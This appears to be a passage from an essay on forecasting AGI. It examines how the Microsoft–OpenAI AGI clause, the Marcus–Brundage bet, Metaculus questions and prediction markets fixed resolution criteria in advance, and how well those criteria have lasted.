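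In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that task length had always been a weak proxy for an Automated Coder, because it was unclear what length corresponds to one, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. Their forecast dates moved slightly earlier, and readers can compare them with the April dates because both refer to the same milestone.

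## Standards fixed in advance: contracts, bets and forecasting questions

Lifland and Kokotajlo could change the evidence they require for an Automated Coder without asking anyone, because no money depended on the result. People who sign a contract or make a bet have to agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast has come true, a bet has been won or a contract clause has been met. Several groups wrote such criteria for AGI years before GPT-6 Astra, and we can now see how well they have lasted.

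### Microsoft's AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this distinction between pre-AGI technology and AGI through the companies' later statements. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter publicly defined AGI, but the two companies could still disagree at length about what its phrase "most economically valuable work" covers.

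In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete standard. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion. This is hopeless as an account of intelligence but makes more sense as a contract term. The figure came from what OpenAI had promised its investors, so Microsoft would keep its rights at least until OpenAI could afford to pay them in full. The test was still less precise than it looks, because it required only the *ability* to generate the profits, and the companies could have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet earned them qualified.

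In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Confirmation would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, which is a good reason to let neither company decide. The panel would remove that bias, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition in their contract was unchanged, but they did not repeat it.

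Two months later the two companies stopped using AGI as a trigger. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. So when Greg Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, no payment depended on whether he was right. Under the October terms, the same statement might have started a dispute over the payments.

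The companies gave up the contract's criteria before anyone had applied them, so we can't know whether the losing side would have accepted the verdict. But this wasn't moving the goalposts. Both companies agreed to the change, announced it before either claimed success, and did not present it as settling whether AGI existed. They needed to know when payments and licences would end, and fixed dates are more reliable for that than a panel's decision.

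The dates are clear, but unlike the original clause, they don't depend on what the systems can do. That clause would have denied Microsoft commercial rights to AGI however early it arrived. The companies had largely abandoned this protection by October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI. Under the present terms, if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that outperforms people at everything, Microsoft can license it like any other product.

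### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage wanted a test that would show which of them was right about AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of their bet on 30 December 2024, soon after Brundage had left a post at OpenAI advising on its readiness for AGI. If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident. (They later pledged to donate these sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.)

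They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as close to the limit of human ability. In the order they list them, that gives:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
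| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did everything in the first two rows would pass only six tasks. To reach eight, it would also need two from the last row, which hardly any human could do. One reader commented under the announcement that the books, screenplays and discoveries verged on superintelligence, and told Marcus he "probably got a good deal."

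Marcus and Brundage agreed on what eight passes would show, but they did not agree that seven would be evidence against generality. So when Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply to Jensen Huang, he could fairly say that AI had not yet produced the evidence he and Brundage had asked for, but he could not use the tasks to prove that AGI had not arrived.

Marcus and Brundage left many details to a panel of judges whom both must accept, and who may take months to decide. Ten separate systems would not count, but the judges can allow some tailoring to each task. The judges are supposed to decide whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware.

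They have also clarified two tasks. The obituaries must now match those in the New York Times in length and quality, which probably makes that task harder. They made the proof task easier after Daniel Litt raised concerns. A program would have to convert all 20 proofs, drawn from different areas, but these would rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries or within a few steps of it. The first change helps Marcus and the second helps Brundage, so neither looks like an attempt to help whoever was losing.

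There is no official count of the tasks that AI has completed, since the judges don't have to rule until the deadline has passed. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. gleem shared his post on Physics Forums in *On Progress Toward AGI*. This roughly matched Marcus's earlier prediction, reported in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025.

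"None" is defensible on a strict reading of several tasks, but a generous judge might already pass the proofs and the discovery. Astra helped to formalise the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which suggests that it could convert many other proofs, though one success doesn't show that it would manage 20 out of 20. The solution itself might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery if the judges accept mathematics as science and the work was cheap enough. Astra also did very well on ARC Prize's small puzzle games, but the video game task covers almost any new game. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps to finish Pokémon Red in May, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

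Forecasters initially favored Marcus. In January 2025, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, showed 54 people giving him an 83% chance of winning. Related forecasts on the same page gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, and a 90% chance for the proofs. The forecasters expected machines to learn to do such things but doubted that they would do eight of them in three years.

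The criteria have not changed so far, and both men have good reason to accept the verdict because they agreed to the tasks and the judges. But the bet doesn't commit anyone else to those criteria. Huang never accepted the ten tasks, and Forrester has already rejected them as too demanding. If AI passes only seven by the end of 2027, Brundage will owe a donation, but people who think AGI arrived in 2026 will have no reason to change their minds.

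### Metaculus and the Atari game

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 as Metaculus's first question about AGI. A second question, about "general" AI, has harder tests. Each question requires one unified system to pass all four of its tests.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
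| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests understanding of ambiguous pronouns | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt |
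| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

The first question defines a "unified" system as one that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. This excludes four separate programs joined together.

Six years later, people were still applying the same four tests for weakly general AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick judged AI to have met three of them, all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model to pass every test. A newer model could probably pass all three, though the condition about training data is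 a problem. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, and data drawn from much of the internet very likely includes more than ten SAT exams. The condition was meant to keep systems from preparing on past exams, but it may now exclude nearly every system capable of passing.

The Atari requirement could keep the question open even if a model could learn the game, because few developers have much reason to spend up to 100 hours of game time teaching their best model a game from the 1980s. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as seemingly "resolved in spirit". In October 2025 the forecast date was 17 October 2027. A 2026 listing from Metaculus showed the question still open, with the forecast date only about six weeks earlier, at 3 September 2027.

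The forecast for general AI moved much more. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* copied the criteria. By early December 2026, the date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030. Forecasters apparently came to expect a machine that can build a model car and fool determined judges much sooner, while their date for a supposedly easier milestone hardly changed.

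Some forecasters ask why anyone still forecasts weakly general AI when chatbots already seem far more general than the phrase implies. The usual answer is that the question is only about those four tests. Others object that a developer could train a single model on the four tasks without making it good at anything else. Both complaints can be right, since passing the tests may be neither necessary nor sufficient for being general. In the Turing tests, a judge can also ask for something that commercial chatbots are trained to refuse. A machine that could imitate a person perfectly could then fail because its developer made it cautious.

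A market on the site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, addresses the complaint directly. It resolves when that question does, and its creator will then say whether the system that met the criteria deserves to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that the creator will say no at 76%. Very few people have traded, and they are predicting one person's judgement, so the figure is only a hint that even the harder tests may not capture what people mean by AGI.

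The Metaculus criteria have thus held up better than Microsoft's contract, though nobody has yet had to accept a verdict based on them. Serious people announced AGI before a machine had satisfied even the "weak" question. The fixed wording has still been useful. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on Metaculus's criteria shortened from 50 years to five, even where the criteria include robotics. Since the tests stayed the same, most of that change must reflect higher expectations of machines rather than a lower standard for AGI.

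### Betting on an announcement

A bet on whether a company will say it has built AGI doesn't require a definition of AGI. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could bet on whether OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" would announce by the end of 2026 that it had created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 12% on 3 June, after about $78,000 of trading.

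Asked at his September briefing whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said only, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios. He is surely an official representative of the company, but he was giving a personal opinion, so traders could disagree about whether his answer counted as an announcement.

Under the market's rules, the September statements did not clearly settle the bet in either direction. The rules make official information from OpenAI the primary source but also count a consensus of credible reporting. Three months before the briefing, ClearMarket had given the market a C for clarity, partly because the rules did not explain what to do if the sources conflicted. In September they nearly conflicted, because Brockman had declined to make a formal declaration but the Axios headline attributed the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI.

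Kalshi, another prediction market, wrote stricter rules for its question on whether any company will announce AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the announcement must be official and must explicitly state that the company has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not qualify. Brockman's remark fails this test because it was personal, and Huang's "AGI has arrived" fails because he was congratulating OpenAI and did not claim that Nvidia had achieved AGI. Traders gave a 64% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029.

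Such rules can produce a clear verdict. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved as no. But such a verdict is about what a company says, and companies choose their words for many reasons. Until April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended if it had declared AGI and the panel had confirmed this. The new contract removed that incentive without changing any model. Someone who treated the market price as a forecast of AI progress would have missed this change in incentives. A payout to Kalshi's traders would also give sceptics no new reason to trust OpenAI's opinion of its own products.

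### Testability and relevance

These cases support the general objection that fixed criteria stay testable only by ceasing to measure what people cared about. People wanted to know when machines would have broad, human-level ability, but what they can now check is a date in a contract, a press release, and performance in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

The objection is partly right, but the question was not written carelessly. In 2020 it was reasonable to think that a single system able to chat, do school mathematics and learn a difficult game would have to be fairly general. Then developers built language models that were excellent at the first two tasks but had little to do with the third. Chatting and school mathematics turned out to be poor proxies for generality, as chess had. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release.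 If a question is meant to last for decades, the reasons for its wording will probably stop applying before it closes.

Precise wording can also produce unintended results without any change in technology. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a prediction market on whether Iran's supreme leader will be out of power. The market's rules count him as out if he is "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and the column asks whether that would include getting stuck in a lift for half an hour and missing an important meeting. Most people would know what the question was meant to cover, but traders' bets depend on its literal wording.

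One response is to rely on judges, as Microsoft and OpenAI planned to and as Marcus and Brundage still do. Judges can ignore the stuck lift and recognize that a model built only to pass four tests isn't general. But their own standards may drift before they meet, as with LEAP's panel. The more discretion they have, the more the question resembles the ordinary dispute about AGI.

Contrary to the objection, a criterion can also be useful without measuring AGI, because we can still score forecasts about a fixed test, as with the Millennium Prize question. But it is misleading to report the result as being about general AI. "Forecasters expect general AI by 2030" will alarm or excite readers who don't know what the tests are, so "Forecasters expect a machine to pass these four tests by 2030" is more accurate.

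It also helps to ask two questions instead of one. The first is whether a system has met the written criteria, and the second is whether a system that meets them deserves the name. Metaculus and Manifold do this between them, though by accident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some system passes the four harder tests by April 2030. If we take Manifold's 76% at face value, and assume that it doesn't depend on the date, there is a 24% chance that such a system would count as AGI. The chance that a system does both by then is:

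0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12

That is far below the 50% that might appear in a headline. It leaves out some of the chance of AGI by 2030, because a machine could be AGI without building a model car. Still, the figure has separate parts for what machines will do and for whether that counts as AGI. If people's standard for AGI rises next year, only the second part needs to change, and the forecast about the four tests can still be scored as written.

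Marcus and Brundage's bet has a similar arrangement. The judges first decide whether AI has done eight of the tasks, and that decision determines who chooses the charities. They may then give a separate opinion on how general the successful systems are, but no money depends on it.
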